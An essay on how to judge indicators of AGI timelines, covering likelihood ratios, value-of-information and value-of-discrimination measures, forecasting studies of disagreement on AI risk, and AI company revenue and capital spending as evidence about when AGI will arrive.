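Richards Heuer of the CIA wrote in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999) that evidence consistent with every hypothesis has no diagnostic value. His example was a high temperature, which shows a doctor that a patient is ill but is little help in identifying the illness. People who follow AI often treat this kind of evidence as support for one view. Someone who expects compounding progress can point to record spending on data centres, rising benchmark scores and a new model every few months, but people who expect steady scaling predicted all of that too.

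Consistency is a crude test, though, since a result can be consistent with two views and still be ten times more probable on one of them. The likelihood ratio captures the difference:

likelihood ratio = P(result | view A) / P(result | view B)

The vertical bar means "given". To use the ratio, an observer multiplies it by the odds she gave the two views beforehand. If she thought view A a third as probable as view B (odds of 1 to 3) and the result has a ratio of 14, her new odds are 14 to 3, so her probability for A rises from 25% to 82%. A ratio of 1.5 would raise it only to 33%.

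Each possible result has its own likelihood ratio. Suppose one forecaster is 99% sure that AI will pass some test next year and another is 90% sure. If AI passes, the ratio is 1.1 in favour of the first forecaster, which is almost no evidence. If it fails, the ratio is 10 to 1 in favour of the second, who gave failure a 10% chance rather than 1%. So an indicator can be worth tracking even when everybody expects the same result, but it doesn't justify much effort, because that result will probably occur and provide little evidence.

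### When the predictions are numbers

Most AI indicators are quantities. Suppose a fast forecaster expects AI to be speeding up AI research by 3x on some date, and a slow forecaster expects 1.5x. Speedups multiply, so they are easier to compare as natural logarithms, here 1.10 and 0.41. Suppose also that each prediction is a bell curve on this log scale, centred at μ, with the same standard deviation σ for both forecasters. A σ of 0.3 means a forecaster is about two-thirds sure the result will be within a factor of 1.35 of her central figure. For the fast forecaster, that is between 2.2x and 4x.

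If x is the logarithm of the result and m is the midpoint between the two centres, comparing the heights of the curves at x gives

ln(likelihood ratio) = (μA − μB) · (x − m) / σ²

A result at the midpoint has a ratio of 1, and the evidence gets stronger as the result moves away from it. If forecaster A is right, x will on average equal μA, which is half the gap away from m. Substituting that gives

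expected ln(likelihood ratio) = (μA − μB)² / 2σ²

In the example, the gap is 0.69 and its square is 0.48. With σ at 0.3, the expected log ratio is 0.48/0.18, or 2.67, and e^2.67 is about 14. A typical result therefore favours the correct forecaster by about 14 to 1.

Now suppose the speedup can only be estimated from a survey that is typically wrong by a factor of two. This noise adds to the forecasters' own uncertainty (the squares of the two spreads add) and raises σ to about 0.8. The expected log ratio drops to 0.48/1.28, or 0.375, which is a likelihood ratio of about 1.5 to 1. The two people disagree as much as before, but the result hardly helps anyone choose between them. It is also more likely to mislead, because it falls on the wrong side of the midpoint 33% of the time, compared with 12% when σ is 0.3.

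Because the formula squares both the gap and σ, halving σ helps as much as doubling the gap. If a survey exaggerates by a known factor, both forecasters can adjust their predictions for it without making the indicator less useful. If the factor is unknown, the exaggeration counts as noise, and repeating the same survey doesn't remove it.

A forecaster who gives a wide range gets less credit for being right and less blame for being wrong. If the fast forecaster's σ is 1 while the slow forecaster's is still 0.3, a result of exactly 3x favours the fast forecaster by only 4 to 1 instead of 14 to 1, and a result of 1.5x counts against her by only 4 to 1. Calculating the strength of the evidence therefore requires each forecaster's range as well as the central figure.

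The formula also needs a prediction from each side, and some views don't supply one. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness* describes this problem in a project that tests rival theories of consciousness. If an experiment doesn't directly test a theory, its supporters may have to add assumptions to get a prediction, and then hold it with little confidence. Researchers who insist on tests where every theory makes a prediction may end up testing something peripheral. In AI, the compounding and steady-scaling views give different figures for the speedup to research. Someone who holds the slow-diffusion view could accept almost any figure, so this indicator can't count for or against that view.

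### Choosing the threshold and the date

People often turn a quantity into a yes-or-no question, which requires picking a threshold. The table compares four thresholds when the fast forecaster expects 3x, the slow forecaster expects 1.5x, and σ is 0.3.

| Threshold | Chance of yes, fast forecaster | Chance of yes, slow forecaster | Ratio if yes | Ratio if no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5x | 99% | 50% | 2 to 1 for fast | 48 to 1 for slow |
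| 2.1x | 88% | 12% | 7 to 1 for fast | 7 to 1 for slow |
| 3x | 50% | 1% | 48 to 1 for fast | 2 to 1 for slow |
| 6x | 1% | Almost none | Over 5,000 to 1 for fast | About 1 to 1 |

An observer who finds the two views equally credible should choose the midpoint on the log scale, which is the geometric mean of the predictions, here about 2.1x. The 12x threshold for Anthropic's survey is close to the log-scale midpoint between its two predicted ranges.

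The 6x question is unlikely to separate the two forecasters, because even the fast one thinks the answer will almost certainly be no, and a no would barely favor either view. A yes would favor the fast forecaster by a huge ratio, but that ratio isn't credible because it depends on the far tail of a bell curve. If the slow forecaster allows a one-in-a-thousand chance that AI research will be going 6x faster, the ratio falls to about 10.

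Even the best threshold loses information, because 2.2x and 4x both count as yes. At the midpoint, the expected log ratio is 1.47, or about 4 to 1, whereas the exact figure would give 14 to 1. Anyone who needs a yes-or-no question for scoring should also publish the exact figure.

The date matters because forecasters who disagree about a growth rate move further apart over time. The two who start from an uplift of 2x assume doubling times of five and ten months. With σ at 0.4 (a figure chosen for illustration), a typical result favours the right one by only 1.2 to 1 after five months and by 3.7 to 1 after twelve. After twenty-four months the formula gives more than 1,000 to 1, but only if σ is still 0.4, and people are much less sure about two years ahead than about five months ahead. If σ has grown to 1 by then, the ratio is about 3 to 1, no better than after twelve months. Waiting therefore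 helps while most of σ comes from measurement noise, but gains little once most of it comes from the forecasters' own uncertainty about growth. Someone who expects AGI in 2028 also has little time to wait.

### Value of information

Before choosing an indicator, a forecaster may want to know how much the answer is likely to change her own mind about AGI. McCaslin and colleagues measure this with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how different one probability distribution is from another. If a forecaster's probability for an event moves from q to p, the divergence is

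KL(p, q) = p · ln(p/q) + (1 − p) · ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

It is zero if nothing changes, and it grows faster than the change itself. Call the long-range question U and the near-term question, or crux, c. Value of information (VOI) is the average divergence over the two answers to c, weighted by how likely the forecaster thinks each one is:

VOI = P(c) · KL(P(U|c), P(U)) + P(not c) · KL(P(U|not c), P(U))

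With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. The most anyone could learn about U is the answer to U itself, which is worth

maximum VOI = −P(U) · ln P(U) − (1 − P(U)) · ln(1 − P(U))

Dividing VOI by this maximum gives the share of the forecaster's uncertainty that she expects the answer to remove.

Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, give an example in which U is an existential catastrophe caused by AI before 2100. A worried forecaster gives U a 25% chance and gives some reassuring event c a 20% chance. If c happens, her probability for U falls to 6.2%, and if it doesn't, it rises to 29.7%. The calculation goes like this:

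1. If c happens, the divergence is KL(6.2%, 25%) = 0.123.
2. If it doesn't, the divergence is KL(29.7%, 25%) = 0.0057.
3. VOI is 0.2 × 0.123 + 0.8 × 0.0057 = 0.029 nats.
4. The maximum for someone at 25% is 0.562 nats, so the question is worth about 5% of the maximum.

Most of the value comes from the less likely answer. Raw figures are directly comparable only if they use the same logarithm base. The institute uses base 10, which gives numbers 2.3 times smaller than natural logarithms do. The code in *The promise of conditional forecasting for parameterizing our models of the world*, an essay on the same method, also uses base 10, although its comments label the result as bits, the unit for base 2. The percentage of the maximum is the same in any base.

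Rosenberg and colleagues chose a logarithmic measure partly because they think a move from 0.1% to 0.2% is often more significant than one from 15% to 18%. The second move is still almost nine times as large in raw divergence, because someone at 0.1% has little uncertainty to lose. But the first is about six times as large when each is expressed as a share of the maximum, so that share is better for comparing a sceptic with a believer.

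The same method works for AGI dates. In the interview example, the answer to the question would move a 30% chance of AGI by 2035 to either 50% or 17%, so the question scores about 10% of the maximum.

Even good indicators normally remove only a small percentage of the uncertainty about an AGI date. Suppose an observer thinks the compounding and steady-scaling views are equally likely, and gives AGI by 2032 a 60% chance if the first is right and 20% if the second is. The midpoint question in the table, with its ratio of 7 to 1, would remove about 7% of her uncertainty about AGI by 2032. Learning for certain which view is right would remove only 13%, since both views leave the date uncertain, so the question provides more than half of that reduction. If noise raised σ to 0.8, the 7% would fall to 1.4%.

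### Value of discrimination

Value of discrimination (VOD) measures how much two people expect to disagree less once they know the answer. McCaslin and colleagues base it on what each person would gain, in expected score, by adopting the other's probability if the other were right. Adding the two gains gives the size of the disagreement, D. For probabilities p and q, the sum simplifies to the gap in probability times the gap in log odds:

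D(p, q) = (p − q) · (ln(p/(1 − p)) − ln(q/(1 − q)))

VOD is the disagreement now minus the disagreement expected after the answer:

VOD = D now − [P(c) · D if c + P(not c) · D if not c]

The two people may also disagree about P(c), so the institute uses the geometric mean of their odds as a compromise. They should expect their views to converge if VOD is positive and to move apart if it is negative. Dividing VOD by their present disagreement gives the share of that disagreement the answer is expected to remove.

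Here is an invented example with two forecasters who disagree about AGI by 2035.

| | Chance of yes on the indicator | AGI by 2035, now | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast forecaster | 70% | 60% | 70% | 37% |
| Slow forecaster | 20% | 20% | 45% | 14% |

Their disagreement is 0.72 now and would fall to 0.26 after a yes or 0.30 after a no. The compromise probability of a yes is 43%, so the expected disagreement is 0.28, and the indicator should remove about 60% of their disagreement. The gap between them would shrink from 40 percentage points to 25 after a yes or 23 after a no. Real people rarely find an indicator that would resolve this much of their disagreement.

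The likelihood ratio uses only the first column of that table. A yes favours the fast forecaster by 70% to 20%, or 3.5 to 1, and a no favours the slow one by 80% to 30%, or 2.7 to 1. An observer can use these ratios to decide whom to trust, whether or not the two forecasters change their minds. VOD predicts whether they will, but it can't show which of them is right, because both could converge on a mistaken view.

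The measures are related, though. If two people think a yes equally likely, the likelihood ratio between them is 1, and VOD cannot be positive as long as their answers are coherent. Neither can expect the answer to raise or lower her forecast on average, because she would already have changed it. They therefore have no reason to expect the answer to bring them closer, and it may well push them apart. To find a question that will bring them closer, they need something near-term that they disagree about.

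A large difference between two groups' forecasts for an indicator isn't sufficient, as one question from Rosenberg and colleagues shows. They asked a group worried about AI and a group of sceptics whether the US government would, by 2030, require AI systems to be tested before deployment. The median forecast was 80% in the worried group and 10% among the sceptics, so a yes would favour the worried group's forecasting by 8 to 1. Yet the median person in each group would not change their estimate of the chance of catastrophe, whatever the answer.

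### How superforecasters rated the interview questions

McCaslin and colleagues used VOI to test whether their expert interviews had produced better questions than those already on forecasting platforms. Eight superforecasters gave one-minute answers to all 75 questions. The team used these answers to help choose a shortlist, and the superforecasters then spent about 20 minutes on each shortlisted question. With a follow-up survey, they rated 13 questions from the interviews and ten popular ones from Metaculus and Manifold. On average, they put the chance of AI-caused extinction by 2100 at 0.25%.

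The ninefold advantage of the interview questions resolving by 2030 was statistically significant (p = .025, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 2.5% of the time). For questions resolving between 2050 and 2070, the advantage was elevenfold but not statistically significant. Popular questions are an easy standard to beat, because platforms don't choose them for their value as indicators.

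Scores for individual questions are much less reliable, and no difference between any two was statistically significant. The highest-scoring 2030 question was whether AI systems would be shutting large numbers of people out of their money, elections or the internet. It scored 3.55% of the maximum, mainly because of one person, who gave the event a 0.5% chance but would raise his estimate of extinction from 0.1% to 10% if it happened. For him, the question scored 25% of the maximum. Without it, the average for the interview questions resolving by 2030 would be about 0.8% instead of 1.2%.

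The question about revenue from deep learning ranked second among those resolving by 2030, scoring 1.68% of the maximum, with seven people answering. Superforecasters gave continued doubling a 33% chance and said on average that it would multiply their estimate of extinction by 2.5. The team also surveyed 11 experts who were worried about AI, four to six of whom answered each question. Those who answered this one gave the doubling a 17% chance, and the question scored 0.64% in their group. If revenue keeps doubling, both groups will become more worried, but the sceptical superforecasters will have predicted it better, having given it about twice the probability that the experts did. An observer who trusted the superforecasters more as a result might end up less worried.

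Near-term questions were also worth less to the experts than later ones. Questions resolving by 2030 averaged 0.63% of the maximum, compared with 5.9% for those resolving between 2040 and 2070 (p = .043). The superforecasters' ratings showed no clear difference.

The quick screening probably missed good questions. To model the experts' views, the team asked colleagues who knew them well to rank the 2030 questions, but the colleagues' rankings ran opposite to the experts' own. One question, about AI buying things by itself, was picked at random from the bottom half of the list. The experts ranked it second and the superforecasters ranked it last.

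### An experiment with people who disagreed

The institute had already run a study of disagreement about AI risk in April and May 2023. Rosenberg and colleagues brought together 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. The participants looked for events by 2030 that would change people's estimates of the probability of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2100. Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and the wider effective altruism community recommended the worried participants. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31. They read background material, argued on a forum and met one to one every two weeks, usually with a moderator.

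The team selected 33 of about 250 ideas for ten-minute forecasts and four for forecasts that took about an hour. Participants gave the probability of each event and the probability of catastrophe if that event happened. The researchers calculated the probability of catastrophe if it didn't.

At the start, the median worried participant gave catastrophe a 25% chance and the median sceptic 0.1%. Eight weeks later, the figures were 20% and 0.12%. Three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because of how governments and the public had reacted to AI that spring. Both sides could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding probably wasn't the main cause of their disagreement.

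The crux expected to bring the groups closest together was whether METR or a similar organisation would find, by 2030, that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. For the median pair of opponents, learning the answer was expected to narrow the gap from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%. The median worried participant gave this finding a 25% chance and the median sceptic 1%, so a yes would favour the worried group's view by 25 to 1. A no, which both thought more likely, would favour the sceptics' view by only 1.3 to 1. An indicator can therefore have a low expected value even when one possible result would be very strong evidence.

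Some popular indicators did badly. The question of whether US growth would average at least 4% a year from 2023 to 2030 had no value for the median person in either group. Many saw no clear link between growth and catastrophe, and some pointed out that 4% isn't extraordinary, since the American economy grew that fast in the late 1990s. A question on AI coding had no value for the median sceptic and little for the median worried participant. Sceptics thought it 70% likely and worried participants 65%, so the answer could hardly favour either side. A question on whether growth would exceed 15% in a single year before 2070 was worth 8.9% of the maximum to the median worried participant, but its deadline is too distant for a near-term indicator.

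The two groups also had almost entirely different lists of important questions. Each group's best question was whether people like themselves would change their minds. *The promise of conditional forecasting for parameterizing our models of the world* suggests that the lists differ because people divide up the world differently. For someone who thinks of "institutional competence" as a single thing, two questions about governments are nearly the same, while someone who treats each crisis separately needs both answers. The essay proposes that opponents forecast on each other's lists instead of sharing one list from the start.

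In *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)*, their summary of the study, Jhrosenberg, AvitalM and colleagues (2024) argue that people who disagree a lot are unlikely to find a single question that would settle much, because if one existed they would already disagree less. This isn't quite right, because two people can agree completely about what an event would mean and still disagree about whether it will happen, in which case one answer could settle nearly all of their disagreement. But 22 people searched for such a question for two months and didn't find one.

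The numbers are also unreliable. The median value of a participant's best question was 5.3% of the maximum in the worried group and 9.5% among the sceptics, but picking the highest of several dozen rough estimates exaggerates the true value. Spending longer on a question could also reverse the direction of an update. In ten-minute forecasts, the median worried participant put catastrophe at 37% if AI killed large and growing numbers of people in two separate incidents by 2030. When the group spent longer on a question about the same kind of escalation, the median was 17%, lower than if the incidents hadn't happened. Either direction makes sense, since such incidents would show that AI is dangerous but might also frighten governments into acting.

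The study later appeared in the journal *Risk Analysis* as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025). All eight superforecasters in *Conditional Trees* had already taken part in this study, so the ratings in *Conditional Trees* are not independent of it. In both studies, most of the sceptics were superforecasters, so the results can't show whether the groups differed because of their opinions or their forecasting skill.

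### Applying this to AGI dates

Both studies were about extinction or catastrophe, so their rankings of questions don't carry over to AGI dates. In the adversarial project, the median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100, and the median worried participant gave 88%. The two groups disagreed mostly about what would happen afterwards. In *Conditional Trees*, a question on whether machines would match human intelligence before 2040 scored only 0.14% of the maximum among superforecasters, even though it is close to being an AGI forecast itself. A low score for revenue, coding or economic growth in these studies is therefore no reason to drop them as indicators of when AGI will arrive.

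The formulas carry over to AGI dates. U can be replaced with "AGI by 2035", or the divergence can be applied to the forecaster's whole distribution over years. Indicators should also score higher than they do for extinction by 2100. Many people's probability of AGI by 2035 is far from both 0% and 100%, so an indicator can reduce their uncertainty more than it could for someone who puts extinction at 0.1%. Three years is also a much larger share of the time until 2035 than of the time until 2100. We won't know how much higher the scores would be until someone runs the same surveys with AGI dates.

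Anyone who asks for a forecast "if this happens" should say what the phrase means. Rosenberg and colleagues found that people could read it as asking about the effect of the event alone, or about everything the event would reveal about the world. The difference could easily matter for AGI dates. A six-month halt to training would delay AGI if nothing else changed, but it might also be a sign that the companies had built something alarming and that AGI was therefore near. The second reading is the right one for an indicator, because the forecaster will know all the circumstances when she revises her date.

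VOI and VOD also assume that people will revise their beliefs as they said they would. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked scholars who had worked with their opponents whether anyone's beliefs had shifted. About 34% said yes, 24% said no, and 41% gave complicated answers. The institute will have a better test in 2030, when most of the adversarial project's questions resolve and researchers can compare the participants' new estimates with those from 2023.

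## Revenue of AI companies

AI companies' revenue is a popular indicator because it measures how much people will pay for what AI systems do. A benchmark score can't go above 100%, and developers can train a model to do well on a particular test. Revenue is limited only by the size of the economy, and customers can stop paying for a model they find useless. If AI is on its way to doing most intellectual work, the companies that sell it should receive a growing share of the money spent on that work.

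Price competition also affects revenue. If it halves the price of a model's output and customers buy three times as much, revenue rises by only half. One reader of the AI Futures Project's August update objected that capability could keep rising while competition between equally good models held revenue down. Something like this may already be happening. According to Hindustan Times' *Don’t expect supersize profits from Anthropic any time soon* (2026), daily use of OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, rose tenfold between early August and October. Over roughly the same period, OpenAI's total annualised revenue rose by about a quarter.

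Investors' subsidies push up an AI company's revenue by letting it charge less and sell more. In the third quarter of 2026, OpenAI had revenue of about $10 billion and an operating loss of $10.9 billion, according to Dagens PS's *Open AI missar målen*, so it spent about two dollars for each dollar it earned, though much of that money goes on research. Another reader of the August update worried about circular financing, in which chip suppliers fund the AI companies that buy their chips. This inflates the suppliers' revenue more directly than the AI companies'.

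A company can also grow by taking customers from a rival, which is no evidence about AI as a whole. Adding up the revenue of the largest companies mostly removes this effect. However, a new sales channel can still raise the total without any improvement in the models. The total also misses AI that firms build for themselves. Meta and Microsoft, two of Anthropic's biggest customers, have been pushing staff towards in-house tools, which lowers Anthropic's revenue even when the staff who switch use AI as much as before.

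### How revenue forecasts have fared

*AI 2027* predicted that the leading company's annualised revenue would reach $18 billion by late 2025. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) puts OpenAI's at about $20 billion, although most other quantities lagged behind the scenario. The revenue result is weak support for the compounding view, because OpenAI had ended 2024 at about $5.5 billion, and simply assuming three- or fourfold growth would have given a prediction of $16.5 billion to $22 billion.

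The scenario projects revenue of $55 billion for the leading company in 2026, about three times the 2025 figure. Anthropic has already passed $55 billion. Again, this doesn't help much in choosing between compounding and steady scaling, because someone who expected steady scaling might also have predicted a threefold rise. The scenario's 2026 valuation of $2.5 trillion for the leading company was too high. Anthropic sought a valuation of about $1 trillion when it listed its shares in November, and was probably still worth well under $2.5 trillion in early December, when the shares traded 45% above the listing price.

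Other forecasters' estimates were much too low. In the 2025 AI Digest survey, 421 people forecast the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025. Their median was $16 billion, and the result was $30.4 billion. Half of these respondents expected machines that beat humans at every task by 2030, so the group was not especially sceptical about AI. Epoch AI explains that the survey gave them an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, when the true total at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Applying the median forecast's growth to the correct figure gives about $22 billion, so the outdated figure accounts for roughly two-fifths of the error. The rest arose because revenue grew 4.8x, while the median forecast implied 3.4x.

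Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher who came third in the survey, predicted about $17 billion. In her review of the year for Planned Obsolescence, she found that her forecasts had been somewhat too high for benchmarks and much too low for revenue. These errors are the opposite of what a common view would imply. That view, put forward by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel among others, is that models become impressive as fast as people with early AGI dates expect but useful only as fast as people with late dates expect.

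For December 2026, Cotra forecast $110 billion for the same three companies, with a 20th percentile of $60 billion and an 80th percentile of $300 billion. OpenAI and Anthropic have together passed her median, which is not very surprising given how wide her range was.

### The latest figures

Most published figures are run rates, which extrapolate recent revenue to a full year. Some come from the companies and others from people who spoke to reporters anonymously.

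| Company | Date | Run rate | Who gave the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | End of July 2026 | Over $65 billion | One unnamed source |
| Anthropic | 30 September | About $71 billion | The company |
| Anthropic | 31 October | About $81 billion | The company, in a regulatory filing |
| OpenAI | 30 September | Close to $50 billion | Its chief financial officer, in an interview |
| OpenAI | 30 November | $50 billion | Unnamed sources |

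The July figure comes from Reuters' *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (2026), and the two later Anthropic figures come from NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Run-Rate Revenue Jumps $10B To $81B*. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026) gives both OpenAI figures. The latest Anthropic and OpenAI figures, which are a month apart, add up to $131 billion.

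A fast-growing company's run rate can be far above its revenue over the past year. Anthropic ended 2025 with a run rate of about $9 billion, but its revenue for that year was nearly $4.6 billion, according to Mint's *Anthropic says it is profitable*. Quarterly revenue is a useful check on run rates. Anthropic told investors that its revenue was $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or $67 billion at an annual rate, which is between its reported run rates for July and September. OpenAI's $10 billion for the quarter comes to only $40 billion a year, though a company that grew quickly during the quarter should have a higher run rate by the end of it.

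The two companies also count sales differently. If a customer pays $100 for AI through a cloud provider, Anthropic can record the whole $100 as revenue and list the provider's cut as an expense, while OpenAI records only its own share of certain partner sales. In September, news outlets reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $70 billion. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, explained that this figure was an attempt to apply Anthropic's method for investors, and that OpenAI's own figure was $50 billion. The companies' combined run rate at the end of September was therefore $121 billion or $141 billion, depending on the method.

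Growth rates over short periods are even less reliable. Anthropic's figures for July and September imply growth of 1.7x a year, while those for September and October imply 4.9x. Large customers may add to the noise. Five of them provided about a quarter of the company's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 (Muppidi and Hirsch, 2026, *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic's business after IPO announcement*), and many customers can cut their spending at any time.

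*An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) estimates that the combined run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic grew 3.1x in 2024 and 4.7x in 2025, when it rose from $6.5 billion to $30 billion. By August 2026 it was $105 billion, an annualized growth rate of 7.5x. You and Bye also saw signs of a slowdown within 2026, which later figures support. Anthropic's quarterly revenue rose by about 45% in the third quarter, a third of the second quarter's growth rate. OpenAI's run rate barely changed in October and November and was nearly 20% below the company's internal outlook. People familiar with the matter blamed this largely on a weak reception for its latest model, GPT-6.2.

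The slowdown may not last. One person at Anthropic's October investor meeting said the company expects a run rate of $110 billion by the end of the year. To get there from $81 billion in two months, it would have to grow by more than 16% a month.

### From revenue to an AGI date

Revenue is one of three quantities from which the AI Futures Project now estimates when the automated coder will arrive. The method starts with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores on dozens of benchmarks into one number. The AI Futures Project found that the leading developer's annualised revenue has grown about tenfold for every 15 ECI points. With R for revenue, E for the index, and R0 and E0 for their present values,

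R = R0 · 10^((E − E0)/15)

The group extrapolates this curve and guesses the leading company's revenue when the automated coder arrives. Its model then predicts when the index will reach the corresponding value. This has an advantage over extrapolating revenue by year because the forecast can allow for slower data-centre construction or for AI speeding up research.

A rough check suggests that the relationship held for most of 2026. The top ECI score was 154 when Cotra made her forecasts, and the August update uses 161. Under the relationship, that seven-point gain implies a 2.9-fold rise in revenue. The leading company's annualised revenue went from about $20 billion (OpenAI) to $65 billion (Anthropic), or 3.25x. Because the leader changed, the comparison also mixes two accounting methods. OpenAI's revenue only about doubled.

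The formula leaves out a company's profit margin and the computing power it uses to serve customers. Even if both stayed fixed, revenue might stop growing exponentially with the index. At the index's current pace of 15 points a year, the formula gives tenfold annual growth. The group thinks this will slow soon and, based on judgement, uses a lower median of 5x to 7x for current growth.

Choosing the revenue that corresponds to the automated coder is harder. If the leading company starts at $81 billion and grows 6x a year, it reaches $500 billion in about one year and $5 trillion in 2.3 years. At 3x a year, reaching them takes 1.7 and 3.8 years. A tenfold disagreement about the threshold moves the date by one to two years, far more than the choice of threshold did in the uplift model. In *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), the group preferred to extrapolate capabilities, partly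 because it was unclear what level of revenue would count as AGI. The group still has to guess the revenue threshold, and it gives the uplift method the most weight.

Kokotajlo was struck that revenue, uplift and time horizons all gave him nearly the same date. The group admits it may have been subconsciously biased when it picked the inputs. All three methods also use the same model of how fast capability will grow, so a mistake in that model would shift all three dates together.

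### When growth slows

Small differences in growth rate soon lead to large differences in revenue. The table shows how long revenue would take to grow from an illustrative combined run rate of $135 billion to $100 trillion, roughly the size of the world economy.

| Growth per year | After one year | After two years | Time to $100 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | $270 billion | $540 billion | 9.5 years |
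| 3x | $405 billion | $1.2 trillion | 6 years |
| 6x | $810 billion | $4.9 trillion | 3.7 years |
| 10x | $1.35 trillion | $13.5 trillion | 2.9 years |

Revenue is unlikely to grow tenfold a year for three years, because there wouldn't be enough customers with the money to sustain it. Even people who hold the compounding view have to predict a slowdown, unless AI makes the whole economy grow extraordinarily fast. A slowdown is therefore informative only if we consider when it happens and how large revenue is by then. If growth settled to 20% or 30% a year when revenue was $300 billion, AI would look like a very successful software industry. If it settled there at $5 trillion, AI would probably be replacing a great deal of paid work.

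The slowdown may take a while to recognise, because growth can look as if it is ending for good between two surges. You and Bye point out that OpenAI's revenue grew more than tenfold after ChatGPT's launch and then slowed to threefold growth in 2024. They suggest that coding agents may have caused a similar surge after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025. The best test is whether customers spend more when a clearly better model comes out. If they don't, the market for this kind of AI is probably close to saturation.

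Revenue can also keep rising after AI capabilities stop improving, because firms take time to adopt existing AI. You and Bye think that if combined revenue passes $300 billion and progress then stops in August 2027, AI will still eventually become a trillion-dollar industry. If the missing-ingredient view is right, a stall in 2027 might not be visible in revenue until 2028 or later.

### What the four views predict

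The ranges below again start from $135 billion at the end of 2026. Only the compounding row uses a published growth rate, the AI Futures Project's 5x to 7x. The group chose that rate for the leading company, not for two companies together. The other rows are rough inferences from each view, and supporters of those views could reasonably choose different numbers.

| View | End of 2027 | End of 2028 |
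|---|---|---|
| Compounding | $675–945 billion | $3.4–6.6 trillion |
| Steady scaling | $340–540 billion | $0.8–2.2 trillion |
| Missing ingredient | $270–540 billion | $0.4–1.1 trillion |
| Slow diffusion | $200–340 billion | $300–840 billion |

The compounding range assumes that companies sell most of what they can produce. A company whose AI was greatly speeding up its own research might prefer to keep scarce computing power for itself, and its revenue would then disappoint just as the feedback loop took hold. Steady scalers expect each year's improvement to bring in more customers, with revenue growing at about the 2024 rate or slightly slower. On the missing-ingredient view, growth is similar until present methods stall, then falls below 2x.

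Revenue is harder to predict from the slow-diffusion view. In Fortune's *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (2026), the economist Benjamin Moll argues that AI insiders predict explosive growth because they extrapolate from their own part of the technology industry to the whole economy. Software companies could spend hundreds of billions of dollars on AI while most other firms changed very little. Even $400 billion would be only about 0.4% of the world economy, which is compatible with slow diffusion. Revenue of $3 trillion in 2028 would be much harder to reconcile with it.

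Revenue grew 4.5x in the past year, from $30 billion to $135 billion. Suppose that a year ago steady scalers had expected 3x and people who expect compounding had expected 6x, and that both thought the result would probably be within a factor of 1.8 of their central figure (a σ of 0.6 on the log scale). The midpoint on that scale is 4.2x, close to the actual growth, so the likelihood ratio is only about 1.1 to 1 in favour of compounding. If Anthropic reaches $110 billion by the end of December and OpenAI stays at $50 billion, the ratio rises to about 1.6 to 1.

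A forecast that AI revenue would grow like a mature technology company's, at about 1.3x, did much worse. With the same σ, the result favours either of the other forecasts over this one by about 7 to 1. But hardly anyone whose view of AGI matters was committed to that forecast. LeCun, for instance, can doubt that language models will lead to AGI and still expect companies to earn a lot from them. Rapid growth so far is good evidence against stagnation, but it barely distinguishes the four views.

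The next year will be slightly more informative. With a σ of 0.6, the 2027 result should typically favour the correct forecast, whether 3x or 6x, by about 2 to 1. Cotra's range for 2026 implies a σ of nearly 1, which would reduce that ratio to 1.3 to 1. After two years, the forecasts differ by a factor of four, and even if σ had grown to 0.9, a typical result would favour the correct one by a little over 3 to 1.

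A yes-or-no question could use the midpoint between the 3x and 6x forecasts as its threshold, which is a combined run rate of about $570 billion at the end of 2027. Quarterly revenue would be a better measure, since Anthropic is now listed and has to publish its results. When revenue is growing this fast, the average run rate over a quarter is lower than the run rate at its end, so the equivalent threshold is about $120 billion in combined revenue for the fourth quarter of 2027. The question also has to specify an accounting method, or a change in how OpenAI records partner sales could decide the answer.

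### Capital spending

Spending on chips and data centres is much less useful for telling the views apart. Steady scalers and people who expect compounding both count on more hardware, and investors who expect neither AGI nor an acceleration may still think ordinary demand for AI will pay for it. The AI Futures Project judged that growth in computing power was mostly on pace with *AI 2027*, but this is little help in deciding which of these groups is right.

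The amounts also include spending that is promised but not yet made. Anthropic has $900.9 billion of commitments, nearly all for computing, and expects to incur $451.6 billion of that by the end of 2030, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). Only $70.7 billion falls due in the twelve months after September 2026, which is less than the company's current run-rate revenue. Anthropic can also leave some contracts early. For example, it is renting computing power from SpaceX until 2029 but can cancel from next year with 90 days' notice. OpenAI has committed to about $750 billion by the end of the decade. These figures are better evidence of the sales that the companies and their lenders expect than of what the models can do.

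A large cut in spending would be more informative than further growth, since it would slow the next generation of models if progress depends on scale. But investors could force a cut even if the technology had not changed. NDTV Profit's *GPT 6.2 Reality Check* reports that OpenAI's missed revenue target contributed to a one-day fall of 5.2% in South Korea's main share index.

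## Share of code written by AI

Several technology companies publish the share of their new code that AI writes. The figure gets press coverage, changes within months and is easy to compare with a prediction. But companies count it in different ways, and it has no fixed relation to how quickly people finish software or AI research.

### The published figures

| Company | Date | AI share | What the company counts |
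|---|---|---|---|
| Google | October 2024 | Over 25% | New code, unit not stated |
| Google | Autumn 2025 | 50% | New code, unit not stated |
| Google | April 2026 | 75% | New code that engineers approved, unit not stated |
| Anthropic | Before February 2025 | Low single digits | Merged code |
| Anthropic | January 2026 | 70–90% | Company-wide code, unit not stated |
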